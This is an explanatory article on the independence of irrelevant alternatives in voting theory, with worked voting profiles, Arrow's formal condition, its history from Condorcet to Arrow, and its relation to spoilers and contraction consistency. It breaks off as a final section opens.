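# Independence of irrelevant alternatives in voting

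## Ballots, voting rules and pairwise majorities

Independence of irrelevant alternatives, usually shortened to IIA, is a condition on methods of group decision. It requires, roughly, that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how its members rank those two, whatever they think of a third. The economist Kenneth Arrow made it one premise of an impossibility theorem, which he worked out as a graduate student and published in 1951. The theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) presents it, is that no procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, including IIA, except in the very simplest cases. Voters face the issue in practice when they worry that a candidate with no chance of winning may still affect who wins.

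The intuition behind the condition comes from ordinary choices. Someone who prefers apple pie to blueberry should not switch to blueberry on learning that cherry is also available. In a joke about Sidney Morgenbesser, a philosopher at Columbia University, he does exactly that. The philosopher Michael Otsuka told it in a comment under Bertram's blog post *morgenbesser anecdotes* (2004). A waitress offers apple or blueberry pie, and Morgenbesser orders apple. When she comes back to say that there is cherry pie too, he changes his order to blueberry. The desserts vary with the teller. In Szpiro's *Lemon Tart or Ice Cream?*, he switches from lemon tart to apple pie when ice cream becomes available. A reviewer for the Hoover Institution called the change of heart "unquestionably absurd".

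The joke concerns one person with one set of tastes, so the odd choice is that person's own. An election combines the opinions of many people who disagree, and an odd result may come from the rule used to combine them, even if every voter was sensible. This section therefore starts with what voters put on their ballots and how different rules turn those ballots into a result.

### From a profile to a result

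On a ranked ballot, a voter lists the candidates from best to worst. Theorists assume that the list is complete, meaning the voter has an opinion on every pair of candidates, and transitive, meaning a voter who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Arrow allowed voters to rank two candidates as equal, but many later writers leave out ties to keep the arithmetic simple.

The *profile* is the complete list of all voters' rankings in one election. It records who cast which ballot, so a rule could follow one named voter and ignore everyone else. The rules below use only the number of voters who hold each ranking, so a small table is enough to show a profile. Analyses usually assume, at least at first, that voters are sincere and report their true preferences.

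A voting rule takes a profile and returns a result. Some rules return a *social ranking*, which orders all the candidates, perhaps with ties. Others name a winner, or a set of tied winners, and leave the losers unranked. In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2021) reserve "voting method" for a function from profiles to winners, and keep Arrow's term "social welfare function" for one that produces a ranking. The winner is at the top of a social ranking, but turning a choice of winner into a ranking takes an extra decision about how to order the losers.

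This sounds pedantic, but it is easy to trip over. Having told the pie joke, Otsuka changed his mind twice, between one in the morning and breakfast, about what exactly Arrow's condition implies. The distinction he ended up needing was between a group that prefers x to y and a group that elects x, since a group can prefer x to y and still elect somebody else. (There is a further wrinkle. In the joke the menu grows, whereas Arrow's condition compares different sets of opinions about one fixed menu.)

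### Eleven voters, three candidates

Suppose that eleven voters rank three candidates as follows.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
| 4 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

A and C could be the candidates of two opposed camps, with B somewhere between them. Only two voters rank B first, and no one ranks B last.

Under **plurality**, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Sincere voters name their favourite, so A wins with 5 votes, less than half the total, while C gets 4 and B gets 2. Plurality is the most widely used voting rule in the world, and it uses only each voter's first choice.

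A **two-round runoff** begins the same way, but if nobody has more than half the votes, the top two candidates compete in a second vote. France elects its president this way. Here A and C advance to the second round. The two voters who liked B best prefer C to A, so C wins by 6 votes to 5.

**Instant-runoff voting**, often called ranked-choice voting in the United States, needs only one set of ranked ballots. The count eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, transfers those ballots to the next remaining candidate on each, and repeats until someone has a majority. Here, the count eliminates B first, both of B's ballots move to C, and C again beats A by 6 to 5.

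With three candidates and no ties, these two runoff rules always agree if voters keep the same rankings, because dropping the last candidate leaves the top two. With four candidates, they can elect different winners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with nineteen voters: seven rank the candidates A B C D, five B C D A, four D B C A, and three C D A B. A two-round runoff sends A and B, with 7 and 5 first places, to the second round, where A wins by 10 to 9. Instant-runoff voting removes C first, and C's 3 votes go to D, giving D 7. B is then last with 5 and is removed, and D beats A by 12 to 7.

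The **Borda count**, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, assigns points to every position on the ballot. With n candidates, the points fall by one per position, from n − 1 for first place to 0 for last. With three candidates, a first place is therefore worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. In the eleven-voter profile, A gets 10 points from five first places. C also gets 10, with 8 from four first places and 2 from two second places. B wins with 13, with 4 from two first places and 9 from nine second places.

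The last method compares the candidates two at a time. A **pairwise majority** comparison counts how many voters rank each of the two above the other, wherever they stand on the ballot. Six voters (the groups of four and two) rank B above A, and five rank A above B. Seven rank B above C, and four rank C above B. Six rank C above A, and five rank A above C. The *margin* of one candidate over another is the difference between the two counts, so B has a margin of 1 over A and 3 over C, while C has a margin of 1 over A.

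B therefore beats each rival head to head. A candidate who does this is called the **Condorcet winner**, after the Marquis de Condorcet, a contemporary of Borda who disagreed with him about how to vote. A *Condorcet rule* is a voting rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

| Rule | Deciding count | Winner | Social ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 5, C 4, B 2 | A | A, C, B |
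| Two-round runoff | C 6, A 5 in the second round | C | C, A, B |
| Instant-runoff voting | C 6, A 5 after B goes out | C | C, A, B |
| Borda count | B 13, A 10, C 10 | B | B, then A and C tied |
| Pairwise majority | B beats A 6–5 and C 7–4; C beats A 6–5 | B | B, C, A |

For the two runoff rules, the social ranking in the table places candidates who lasted longer above those eliminated earlier. Holliday and Pacuit use the same method to extend instant-runoff voting from picking a winner to ranking the candidates.

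Each of the three candidates therefore wins under some rule that is in common use or has a long history, even though the voters' preferences stay the same. The plurality ranking is the reverse of the pairwise majority ranking. A wins under plurality but would lose a head-to-head contest against either of the others. Borda pointed out in the 1780s that this could happen.

### Counting wins and adding up votes

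The Borda count and pairwise majority agree here, and the two methods are closely related. Each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below them, so a candidate's Borda total is the number of votes they would receive across all head-to-head contests. B's 13 points are the 6 votes B receives in the contest with A plus the 7 in the contest with C.

The difference lies in what happens to those numbers afterwards. Condorcet looked at who wins each contest, and a win by one vote is as good as a landslide. Borda added up the votes across all the contests, so the size of each result counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the split with twenty-one voters and four candidates:

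| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A B C D |
| 5 | A C B D |
| 7 | B D C A |
| 6 | C B D A |

C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 13 votes to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. B also beats A by 13 to 8. B has a higher Borda total than C, 44 to 38, because all 21 voters rank B above D, while only 14 rank C above D.

Theorists have never settled which of them should win. The mathematician Donald Saari and the philosopher Michael Dummett have defended the Borda winner, while others, including the political scientist Steven Brams, have defended the Condorcet winner. C has a majority against every opponent, and B's lead depends heavily on where voters rank D, whom nobody ranks first. The argument for B is that it seems hard to justify letting a single vote in one contest outweigh everything else on the ballots.

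### When majorities run in a circle

Condorcet found that pairwise majorities can form a cycle. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates A B C, a second ranks them B C A, and a third ranks them C A B. The first and third voters prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A.

This is a **majority cycle**, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. There is no Condorcet winner, since each candidate loses to another. There is no social ranking either, because any order of the three would put some candidate above another whom a majority prefers. Each of the three voters has a complete and transitive ranking, and the cycle appears only when a majority vote combines them.

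A Condorcet rule therefore needs a way to handle cycles, and Condorcet rules differ mostly in how they handle them. Black's procedure, for instance, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the Borda count. Copeland's rule scores each candidate by head-to-head wins minus losses, so all the candidates in the three-voter cycle tie at zero.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often cycles occur. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) simulated elections based on the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. More than 99% of them had a Condorcet winner, so the choice among Condorcet rules made no difference to the results. However, these results depend on the simulation's assumptions. Holliday and Pacuit point out that researchers have found cycles in some large real elections, and that there is still too little evidence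 to know how common cycles are in electorates of different sizes. Researchers have studied committees and boards, where a few votes decide the outcome, much less than national elections.

### Ballots that grade instead of rank

A ranking shows that a voter prefers A to B, but not how strongly, which is called *preference intensity*. Arrow left intensity out on purpose because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's strength of feeling to another's. Some rules still collect something like it with a *rated ballot*, on which voters give each candidate a score, a grade or a simple approval instead of a rank.

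Under **approval voting**, each voter approves as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. The rankings alone do not determine the winner, even if everyone votes sincerely, because voters with the same ranking can approve different numbers of candidates. In the eleven-voter profile, A wins with 5 approvals if everyone approves only their first choice, and B wins with 11 if everyone approves their top two. C wins with 6 if the two voters who rank B first also approve C and the rest approve only their first choice.

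**Score voting**, or range voting, lets each voter give every candidate a number from a fixed scale, and the candidate with the highest average wins. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, five voters grade three candidates from 0 to 4.

| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

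Three of the five voters grade C above A, and three grade C above B, so C would be the Condorcet winner if the grades were converted to rankings. Score voting still elects A. The two voters who favour A over C do so by 3 and 2 points, while the three who favour C do so by 1, 2 and 1. The 5 points in A's favour outweigh the 4 in C's because the smaller group expressed stronger preferences on the ballot's scale.

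## What Arrow's condition says

Arrow's IIA applies to rules that produce a social ranking. If every voter ranks x against y the same way in two profiles with the same candidates, the social ranking of x and y must be the same in both. The "irrelevant" alternatives are all the candidates other than x and y, including any with a serious chance of winning.

### The formal statement

Write f for the rule, P and P′ for two profiles, and f(P) for the social ranking that f produces from P. The restriction of P to x and y, written P|{x,y}, is what remains of each ballot after erasing every other candidate. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as standard, with the symbols slightly simplified, f satisfies Arrow's IIA when, for all candidates x and y and all profiles P and P′:

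> if P|{x,y} = P′|{x,y}, then f(P)|{x,y} = f(P′)|{x,y}.

Three voters who rank the candidates A B C, B C A and C A B produce a majority cycle. Erasing B from these rankings leaves A C, C A and C A. If the same voters had instead ranked the candidates B A C, C A B and B C A, respectively, erasing B would leave the same three rankings. A rule that satisfies the condition must therefore rank A and C the same way in both cases, even though every voter has moved B.

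The condition applies only if each voter ranks A and C the same way in both profiles. If the first two voters traded ballots, the totals for A and C would stay the same but the restrictions would differ, so the condition would not apply. The difference between matching each voter's ranking and matching the totals matters only for rules that treat some voters differently from others.

A voter can rank x above y, y above x, or the two equal, and "the same way" means the same one of these three. The encyclopedia warns against a similar formula that compares only which voters find x *at least as good as* y in each profile. Suppose a group wants to adopt a reform if everyone thinks it an improvement, and to keep the status quo if everyone is indifferent. Arrow's condition allows this because voters rank the pair differently in the two cases. The other formula forbids it because everyone finds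 the reform at least as good as the status quo in both cases.

P and P′ have the same voters and the same candidates and differ only in how the voters rank the candidates. Removing a candidate from the ballot is a different change, and a different condition covers it. A single election result can never violate Arrow's IIA, because a violation always involves a second profile, usually one that nobody submitted. The economist Ian Little objected to comparing profiles in this way in 1952. If tastes change, he wrote, there is "a new world and a new order", and he saw no reason why the new order should correspond to the old one in any particular way.

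### A seven-voter example

Here are two profiles for the same seven voters.

| Number of voters | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A B C | A B C |
| 2 | B A C | B A C |
| 2 | B C A | C B A |

In the first profile, plurality gives B 4 votes, A 3 and C none, so it ranks B above A. In the second, the last two voters have moved C above B, so A gets 3 votes and B and C get 2 each. Plurality now ranks A above B, and A wins. This violates Arrow's IIA because no voter has changed their order of A and B, with three putting A higher and four putting B higher in both profiles.

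The condition does not determine which of the two results was right. A rule passes this test if it puts A above B both times or B above A both times, even though most of the voters prefer B. A rule may also rank B and C differently the second time, because the last two voters changed how they ranked those two. Plurality moves them from B above C to a tie.

A single pair of profiles can show that a rule violates the condition, but not that it satisfies it. The Borda count ranks B above A in both of these profiles, by 11 points to 8 and then by 9 to 8, but a different pair shows that it violates the condition.

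### What a rule may not use

Plurality fails the condition because it uses positions on the ballot. Whether a voter ranks B first depends on where they put C, so counting first places makes the comparison of A and B depend on opinions about C.

The condition also rules out comparing two candidates by how many others a voter ranks between them. In the Borda count, the gap between x and y on any one ballot is one point, plus one more for each candidate between them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter ranks the candidates A B C D and two rank them B A C D. With 3 points for first place and 0 for last, B leads A by 8 to 7. The first voter then moves B to the bottom, giving A C D B. This voter still prefers A to B, but two candidates now separate them, so the gap on that ballot grows from 1 point to 3. B's total falls to 6, and A leads with 7.

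The condition also bars a voting rule from using results against third candidates to rank x and y. Copeland's rule scores candidates by their head-to-head wins minus losses against all rivals, so its ranking of x and y depends partly on their results against other candidates. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A B C, B C A and A C B. A beats both rivals and B beats C, so the scores are 2 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C. If the third voter swaps A and C, giving C A B, the majorities form a cycle and all three candidates tie at zero. A still beats B by 2 votes to 1, but the social ranking of the two has changed from A above B to a tie. This change required only one voter to swap two neighbouring candidates, and the political scientists John Patty and Elizabeth Penn have proved that a version of the condition limited to such swaps is equivalent to the full condition. The Borda count also uses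 results against third candidates, since a candidate's score is the total of their votes across all head-to-head contests.

Arrow's condition allows the ranking of x and y to depend on each voter's order of the two and on anything that does not come from the ballots. People often leave out the second part when they summarise the condition as saying that the ranking depends "only" on preferences between x and y. The encyclopedia's example is a transfer of money from Peter to Paul, which Paul wants and Peter does not, whichever of them is rich. A rule that satisfies the condition may favour the transfer when Peter is rich and oppose it when Paul is, because these are two different pairs of alternatives and the condition applies to each pair separately. Similarly, a club could require two thirds of the votes to rank a challenger above the sitting president and a bare majority for every other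 pair. This may be unfair to challengers, but it does not violate Arrow's IIA.

### Rules that satisfy it

Some rules easily satisfy the condition. Under a **dictatorship**, the social ranking copies one particular voter's ballot. That voter's order of x and y alone settles the pair, so third candidates have no effect. Arrow defines a dictator slightly more loosely, as anyone whose strict preferences always prevail, so other voters can matter where the dictator is indifferent.

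A rule with an **imposed ranking** produces the same social ranking whatever the votes, so it satisfies the condition trivially. For example, it might always rank A above B and B above C, even if every voter ranks C first.

The **unanimity rule** ranks x above y only if every voter does. Holliday and Pacuit, who call it the Pareto rule, think it may suit a small club whose members value agreement and often reach it. In a contested election, it ranks very few pairs. In the first seven-voter profile, it ranks only B above C, the one pair on which all the voters agree. In the second, it ranks no pairs. Adding two voters with exactly opposite ballots to any electorate leaves every pair unranked.

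The rule also fails to produce a proper social ranking. In the first seven-voter profile, it places B above C but places A neither above nor below either of them. Treating A as tied with both would not give a ranking, because B and C would then have to be tied too.

**Pairwise majority** is the serious candidate for a rule that meets the condition, since it ranks x against y by counting only the voters on each side of that question. In both seven-voter profiles, B beats A by 4 to 3 and A beats C by 5 to 2. B also beats C, by 7 to 0 in the first profile and 5 to 2 in the second, so the social ranking is B, A, C each time. The rule treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, and it decides every pair when the number of voters is odd and no ballot contains ties. In some profiles, however, the pairwise results form a majority cycle instead of a ranking. Requiring a two-thirds majority does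 not prevent this, because each winning side in the three-voter cycle has exactly two thirds of the votes.

In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) remarks that very few rules satisfy the condition. He gives majority rule as an example, with the same reservation about cycles, and Arrow's theorem explains why nobody has found a better one.

### From Condorcet to Arrow

The condition is much older than its name. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives before Arrow* (McLean, 1995) traces it to Condorcet and his younger associate Pierre Daunou. The theory of voting as a whole has a similar history. The political scientist Iain McLean has said that people discovered it four times and lost it three times, a line quoted in the Mathematical Association of America's article *The French Connection*.

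A passage in Condorcet's *Essai* of 1785 may anticipate a principle like independence of irrelevant alternatives, though McLean (2019), in *Precursors to Public Choice*, calls the passage "deeply obscure". In 1788, Condorcet gave a much clearer example, with 81 voters and three candidates.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | Peter, Paul, Jack |
| 1 | Peter, Jack, Paul |
| 29 | Paul, Peter, Jack |
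| 10 | Paul, Jack, Peter |
| 10 | Jack, Peter, Paul |
| 1 | Jack, Paul, Peter |

Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, so he is the Condorcet winner. But the Borda count gives Paul 109 points, Peter 101 and Jack 33. Paul scores higher than Peter because he gets nine more votes against Jack, 69 to Peter's 60, which outweighs his one-vote loss to Peter. Condorcet complained that the points method mixes up votes comparing Peter and Paul with votes comparing either of them with Jack. He wrote that the method will lead to error as long as it "relies on irrelevant factors to form its judgement".

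A single profile cannot violate Arrow's condition, which compares two profiles, but a second is easy to construct. If all 81 voters moved Jack to the bottom and changed nothing else, Peter would have 122 points and Paul 121, reversing their order. McLean reports that Arrow saw a draft translation of Condorcet's passage in 1990 and was surprised that someone had had the idea almost two hundred years before him. Arrow also pointed out, correctly, that Condorcet had never stated it as a formal axiom.

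On Daunou's recommendation, France's National Institute, which had replaced the royal academies after the Revolution, adopted the Borda count in the 1790s for electing members. Napoleon, who was a member, asked for a review in 1800, and Daunou turned against the method in his report of 1801. In the translation that the MAA quotes, he objects that the points of two candidates vary with "the number of their other competitors" and with the ranks that these others obtain before, after or between the two, but a direct comparison of two candidates is "independent of all other relations".

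Daunou's sentence contains two complaints. The complaint about ranks is in substance Arrow's condition. The other, about the number of competitors, concerns candidates joining or leaving the race, which Arrow's condition does not cover.

The idea next appears on record in 1938, in "A Paradox in the Scoring of Competing Teams", a two-page note in *Science* by the American mathematician Edward Huntington. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Voting theory*, Huntington showed that Borda-type scoring breaks what he called the "principle of relevance", because a new competitor who is nobody's favourite can change the winner.

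Such scoring is still common. *Social choice violations in rank sum scoring* lists cross-country running and several team snowboarding events as examples. In cross-country, a team's score is the sum of its runners' finishing places, and the lowest total wins. Suppose teams X, Y and Z have three runners each, who finish in the order X Y X Y Y X Z Z Z. X wins with 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 to Y's 2 + 4 + 5 = 11. If Z's runners all speed up and pass X's last runner, the order becomes X Y X Y Y Z Z Z X. X's score rises to 13 and Y's stays at 11, so Y wins, although no runner from X or Y has overtaken a runner from the other team. Z is last both times.

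Condorcet, Daunou and Huntington all used the idea to criticise scoring by points. Arrow instead made it one of the properties that a procedure ought to have, and asked which of all possible procedures have them. He set out this approach in a 1950 article, "A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare", and at greater length in his 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values*.

The book's wording differs from the modern one. It concerns choices from a set S of available candidates, where society chooses the members of S that are highest in the social ranking. If every voter orders the members of S the same way in two profiles, society must choose the same members of S in both. For rules that produce a social ranking, this is equivalent to the version about pairs. When S contains only x and y, the choice shows how society ranks them. Conversely, if society ranks every pair in S the same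 way in both profiles, the same candidates are at the top of S in both.

Arrow illustrated the condition with a candidate who dies after the poll. The example has confused readers ever since, because it removes a candidate without changing anyone's opinions. In the second edition, in 1963, Arrow gave a different reason, arguing that society can observe preferences among the available options but has "no way to observe preferences among alternatives not feasible for society". The philosopher Bengt Hansson replied in 1973 that this justifies, at most, ignoring candidates who are not available, whereas the condition applies to every set S, including pairs of candidates whose rivals are all on the ballot.

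## What changes when a candidate is added or removed

Daunou's complaint about the number of competitors and the Morgenbesser joke both concern a change in the available options while preferences stay the same. Arrow's IIA instead keeps the set of options fixed and varies the preferences.

The condition that Morgenbesser breaks is **contraction consistency**. In an election, it says that a winner still wins when some of the other candidates drop out and the ballots otherwise stay the same. For a single person, write C(Y) for whatever that person would choose from a menu Y, allowing several options in case of a tie. If Z is a shorter menu taken from Y, the condition is:

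> Z ∩ C(Y) ⊆ C(Z).

Under this condition, a person who would choose something from a longer menu would also choose it from a shorter one that still includes it. Morgenbesser chooses blueberry from three pies, so he should also choose it when only apple and blueberry are offered, but he takes apple.

The statistician Herman Chernoff published the condition in 1954, and many economists know it by Amartya Sen's label, property α. Some writers have also called it "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Holliday and Pacuit quote the economist Kotaro Suzumura's warning about the "occasional unfortunate confusions" that resulted.

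### Spoilers

A **spoiler** is a losing candidate whose removal would change the winner. Suppose again that five of the eleven voters rank the candidates A B C, four rank them C B A and two rank them B C A. Plurality elects A with 5 votes. Without B, the two B C A voters support C, who beats A by 6 to 5, so B is a spoiler. C is also a spoiler, because without C the four C B A voters support B, who beats A by 6 to 5. Instant-runoff voting elects C, and A is the spoiler because B would beat C by 7 to 4 without A.

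One set of ballots is enough to find a violation of contraction consistency by removing a candidate and counting again, whereas testing Arrow's IIA requires a second set. The recount does assume that voters would have ranked the remaining candidates the same way if the removed one had never stood. Holliday and Pacuit point out that never appearing on the ballot differs from withdrawing after the vote, even though the two are mathematically equivalent.

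Spoilers and violations of contraction consistency do not always coincide. If removing a loser leaves the old winner tied with another candidate, the result has changed, but the condition still holds because the old winner is still among the winners. Removing two losers together can also change the winner when removing either one alone would not. Suppose that under plurality A gets 6 votes, C 3, B 2 and D 2, and the supporters of B and D all have C as their second choice. Removing either B or D leaves C with 5 votes and A still ahead. Removing both gives C 7 votes, so C wins.

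### The dead candidate and the deleted candidate

Arrow introduced his condition with a story in which only the list of candidates changes. One candidate dies after voters have submitted their rankings. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow says that society should choose by "blotting out completely the dead candidate's name" and applying the procedure to what remains of each ballot. Otherwise the result would depend on the accident of whether the candidate died before or after polling day. He concludes that society's choice from a set of candidates should depend only on how individuals order the members of that set. He then states the condition formally, for two different sets of individual rankings.

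Arrow's second illustration uses the Borda count, with 4 points for first place and 1 for last. Two voters rank four candidates in the order x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins. Arrow says that deleting y should make no difference, especially as all three voters prefer x to y. But deleting y produces a tie between x and z.

| Candidate | Points with all four | Points after deleting y and recounting |
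|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 7 |
| y | 7 | – |
| z | 8 | 7 |
| w | 5 | 4 |

The tie arises because y stood between x and z on the first two ballots. With y in the race, x gains 2 points on z from each of those ballots and loses 2 on the third, for a lead of 2. Without y, x gains only 1 point from each of the first two and still loses 2 on the third, where w separates them.

In both illustrations a candidate disappears and every voter's opinion stays the same, so neither illustrates the condition it is supposed to support. Hansson and the economist Paramesh Ray, both in 1973, and Suzumura ten years later argued that Arrow had mixed up a condition comparing different profiles with a condition, such as contraction consistency, comparing different lists of candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also calls it unclear why Arrow thought that the dead candidate involved a second profile.

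The Borda illustration satisfies contraction consistency, since x is still a joint winner. It violates a companion property that Sen called β, which requires that if two candidates both win from a shorter list, they either both win or both lose when the list is lengthened. Here x and z both win from the list of three, but only x wins from the list of four.

### Keeping the result or counting again

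Arrow's illustrations don't specify how society should choose after a candidate is removed. It can keep the original social ranking and cross out the removed candidate. In the Borda illustration, x still wins this way, with 10 points to z's 8 and w's 5. Or it can erase the candidate from every ballot and apply the rule again, which produces the tie. Holliday and Pacuit call these the *global* and *local* choice functions, respectively.

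If society keeps the original ranking and just deletes the removed candidates, the top candidate stays on top as long as they are still in the race. Every rule that produces a social ranking, including the Borda count, therefore satisfies contraction consistency. If society instead recounts the ballots without the removed candidates, the Borda count fails. Among Condorcet's 81 voters, Paul beats Peter by 109 points to 101 when Jack is in the race, but Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 without Jack.

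Arrow's wording of IIA requires that if every voter ranks the candidates in a set S the same way in two profiles, society must choose the same members of S in both. Any rule satisfies this if society erases everyone outside S and recounts, because the remaining ballots are identical in both profiles. The requirement constrains the choice of rule only if society keeps the ranking it computed from the full list of candidates, and then the Borda count fails it.

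| Condition | Keeping the original result | Recounting the reduced ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction consistency | Every rule with a social ranking passes | The Borda count fails |
| Arrow's IIA, stated for choices from S | The Borda count fails | Every rule passes |

Complaints about spoilers belong in the top right cell of the table, and Arrow's theorem belongs in the bottom left. The Borda count violates independence in both cells because the difference in points a ballot gives two candidates depends on how many others the voter ranks between them.

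### Was Arrow confused?

There is good evidence that Arrow distinguished changes in the set of alternatives from changes in individual values. Shortly after the Borda illustration, he says that requiring a social ranking for every profile governs what happens "as the set of alternatives varies and individual orderings remain fixed". The independence condition, by contrast, supposes a fixed set of alternatives and concerns changes in individual values. He therefore treated consistency between longer and shorter lists of alternatives as part of the requirement for a single social ranking.

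Holliday and Pacuit argue that the story of the dead candidate is still at most a reason to recount the ballots without that candidate. Suppose the eleven voters use plurality with ranked ballots and B dies the day before the election. C beats A 6 to 5. If B dies the day after and officials recount the reduced ballots, C wins by the same score. The date of death makes no difference, as Arrow wanted, but B would have been a spoiler if alive. A rule can therefore meet every requirement in the story and still violate both Arrow's IIA and contraction consistency.

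Holliday and Pacuit consider four things Arrow might have meant by the Borda example. Only one fits his official definitions, and it keeps the original scores, so x remains the sole winner instead of tying. The other three all amount to recalculating the scores.

In their reconstruction, Arrow wanted the two ways of choosing to agree. He had in mind a broader condition that applies even when the lists of candidates differ, and both illustrations make sense as arguments about it. The economists Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman had already defended Arrow against the charge of confusion in 1991. Holliday and Pacuit link them with an interpretation in which the full list contains everyone who could conceivably hold the office, perhaps millions of people, and S contains those on the ballot. Independence then means ignoring what voters think of people who are not standing. Holliday and Pacuit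 object that any real voting rule has to ignore those opinions, because ballots do not record them.

The reconstruction is a plausible account of what Arrow intended, but his "therefore" still needs another premise. A candidate's death is a reason to recount the ballots. The broader condition follows only if we also assume that a single social ranking should settle the choice from every possible list of candidates.

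### The variable-candidate version

Holliday and Pacuit call the broader condition **variable-candidate IIA**. If every voter ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the social ranking of x and y must be the same in both, even if the profiles differ in who the other candidates are or how many there are. They prove that a rule satisfies this condition exactly when keeping the result and recounting always give the same winners.

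Variable-candidate IIA implies Arrow's IIA, which is the special case where both profiles have the same candidates. It also implies contraction consistency under a recount, meaning that a candidate who wins from a long list also wins from any shorter list that includes them. If the candidate lost from the shorter list, some rival would rank above them there. By variable-candidate IIA, that rival would also rank above them on the long list, so the candidate could not have won from it.

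Neither of the two weaker conditions, Arrow's IIA and contraction consistency, implies the other. A rule that copies Ann's ballot when there are three candidates and Bob's when there are two satisfies Arrow's IIA, because it is a dictatorship for any fixed list of candidates. But it violates contraction consistency. If Ann ranks the candidates A B C and Bob ranks them B A C, A wins the three-way race and B wins once C leaves. A rule that puts Ann's favourite first and orders everyone else by the Borda count satisfies contraction consistency, because her favourite wins from every list that includes them. But it violates Arrow's IIA, because the order of two other candidates can depend on how voters rank a third.

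Holliday and Pacuit give an example of the second kind in which no voter has special power. Under their rule, x defeats y exactly when every voter prefers x to y and some third candidate loses to x by pairwise majority but does not lose to y. The winners are the candidates nobody defeats. Removing candidates can cancel a defeat by removing the third candidate it relied on, but it can never create one, so any winners who remain still win. The rule violates Arrow's IIA because x defeats y if every voter ranks them x z y, but not if every voter ranks them x y z.

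The two conditions together do not imply the variable-candidate version. A rule that copies Ann's ballot when there are three or more candidates, and declares a tie when there are two, satisfies both. But if Ann prefers x to y, the rule ranks x above y when a third candidate is running and ties them when x and y run alone, even though no voter has changed how they rank the two.

*Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) defines IIA by comparing two profiles, then calls it equivalent to requiring that deleting any candidate leave the ranking of the others unchanged. This is true of the variable-candidate version of IIA. If every candidate except x and y is deleted, one at a time, the order of x and y must stay the same, so it has to match the result of a two-candidate election. The equivalence fails for Arrow's version, which uses a fixed list of candidates,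 as the rule that switches from Ann to Bob shows.

The difference between contraction consistency and Arrow's IIA matters when someone proposes to give up one of them. Any rule that follows the majority in two-candidate elections violates contraction consistency when there is a majority cycle, whether or not the rule satisfies Arrow's IIA.

### Treating an absent candidate as last

Maskin keeps Arrow's fixed list of candidates. To discuss spoilers, he treats a candidate who does not run as one whom every voter ranks last. Adding that candidate to the race is then a change in the ballots, so Arrow's IIA applies.

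In Condorcet's election, Peter would lead Paul by one Borda point if Jack did not run. The lead would be the same if Jack ran and all 81 voters ranked him last, because Peter and Paul would each gain one point per ballot.

The device assumes that a candidate whom every voter ranks last has no effect on the others. This is true of plurality, the Borda count and instant-runoff voting, which eliminates such a candidate with no ballots to transfer. But some rules count last places. Suppose the winner is the candidate whom the fewest voters rank last. If everyone ranks Jack last, Peter and Paul tie with no last places. If Jack is absent, 41 voters rank Paul last and 40 rank Peter last, so Peter wins.

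Arrow's IIA implies the variable-candidate version only with the added assumption that removing a candidate ranked last on every ballot does not change the social ranking of the others. Moving a candidate to the bottom of every ballot does not change how any voter ranks two other candidates, x and y, so under Arrow's IIA the social ranking of x and y stays the same. Under the added assumption, removing the candidate from the ballots then leaves that ranking unchanged too. People who describe Arrow's IIA as a ban on spoilers usually rely on this assumption without stating it.

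Maskin's definition of a spoiler is also narrower than the usual one. For him, A spoils the election for B if B beats C when everyone ranks A last, but C beats B once some voters move A to the top. This captures the familiar case in which A takes first-place votes from B. It cannot happen under the Borda count, because a voter who moves A from last to first lowers B and C by one point each. Jack nevertheless makes Peter lose, mainly because ten voters rank him between Paul and Peter, so he is a spoiler in the ordinary sense but not in Maskin's. Maskin argues that a weaker condition than Arrow's is enough to prevent spoilers, but the Borda count satisfies that condition, so the condition does not rule out spoilers like Jack.

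### The same name in bargaining and individual choice

Two other conditions share the name. In John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, two people choose from a set of possible agreements and receive a fixed fallback if they fail to agree. Nash's condition requires that they still reach the same agreement if the fallback stays the same and only agreements they would not have chosen become unavailable. This is contraction consistency applied to bargains. The psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 condition requires that the ratio between one person's probabilities of picking x and y stay the same whatever else is on offer. A diner who picks apple pie twice as often as blueberry should still do so when cherry is added. Both conditions concern changes in the options while tastes stay fixed, and neither involves combining voters' rankings.

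## Why almost no rule can satisfy it

Suppose that 100 voters rank three candidates as follows.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |

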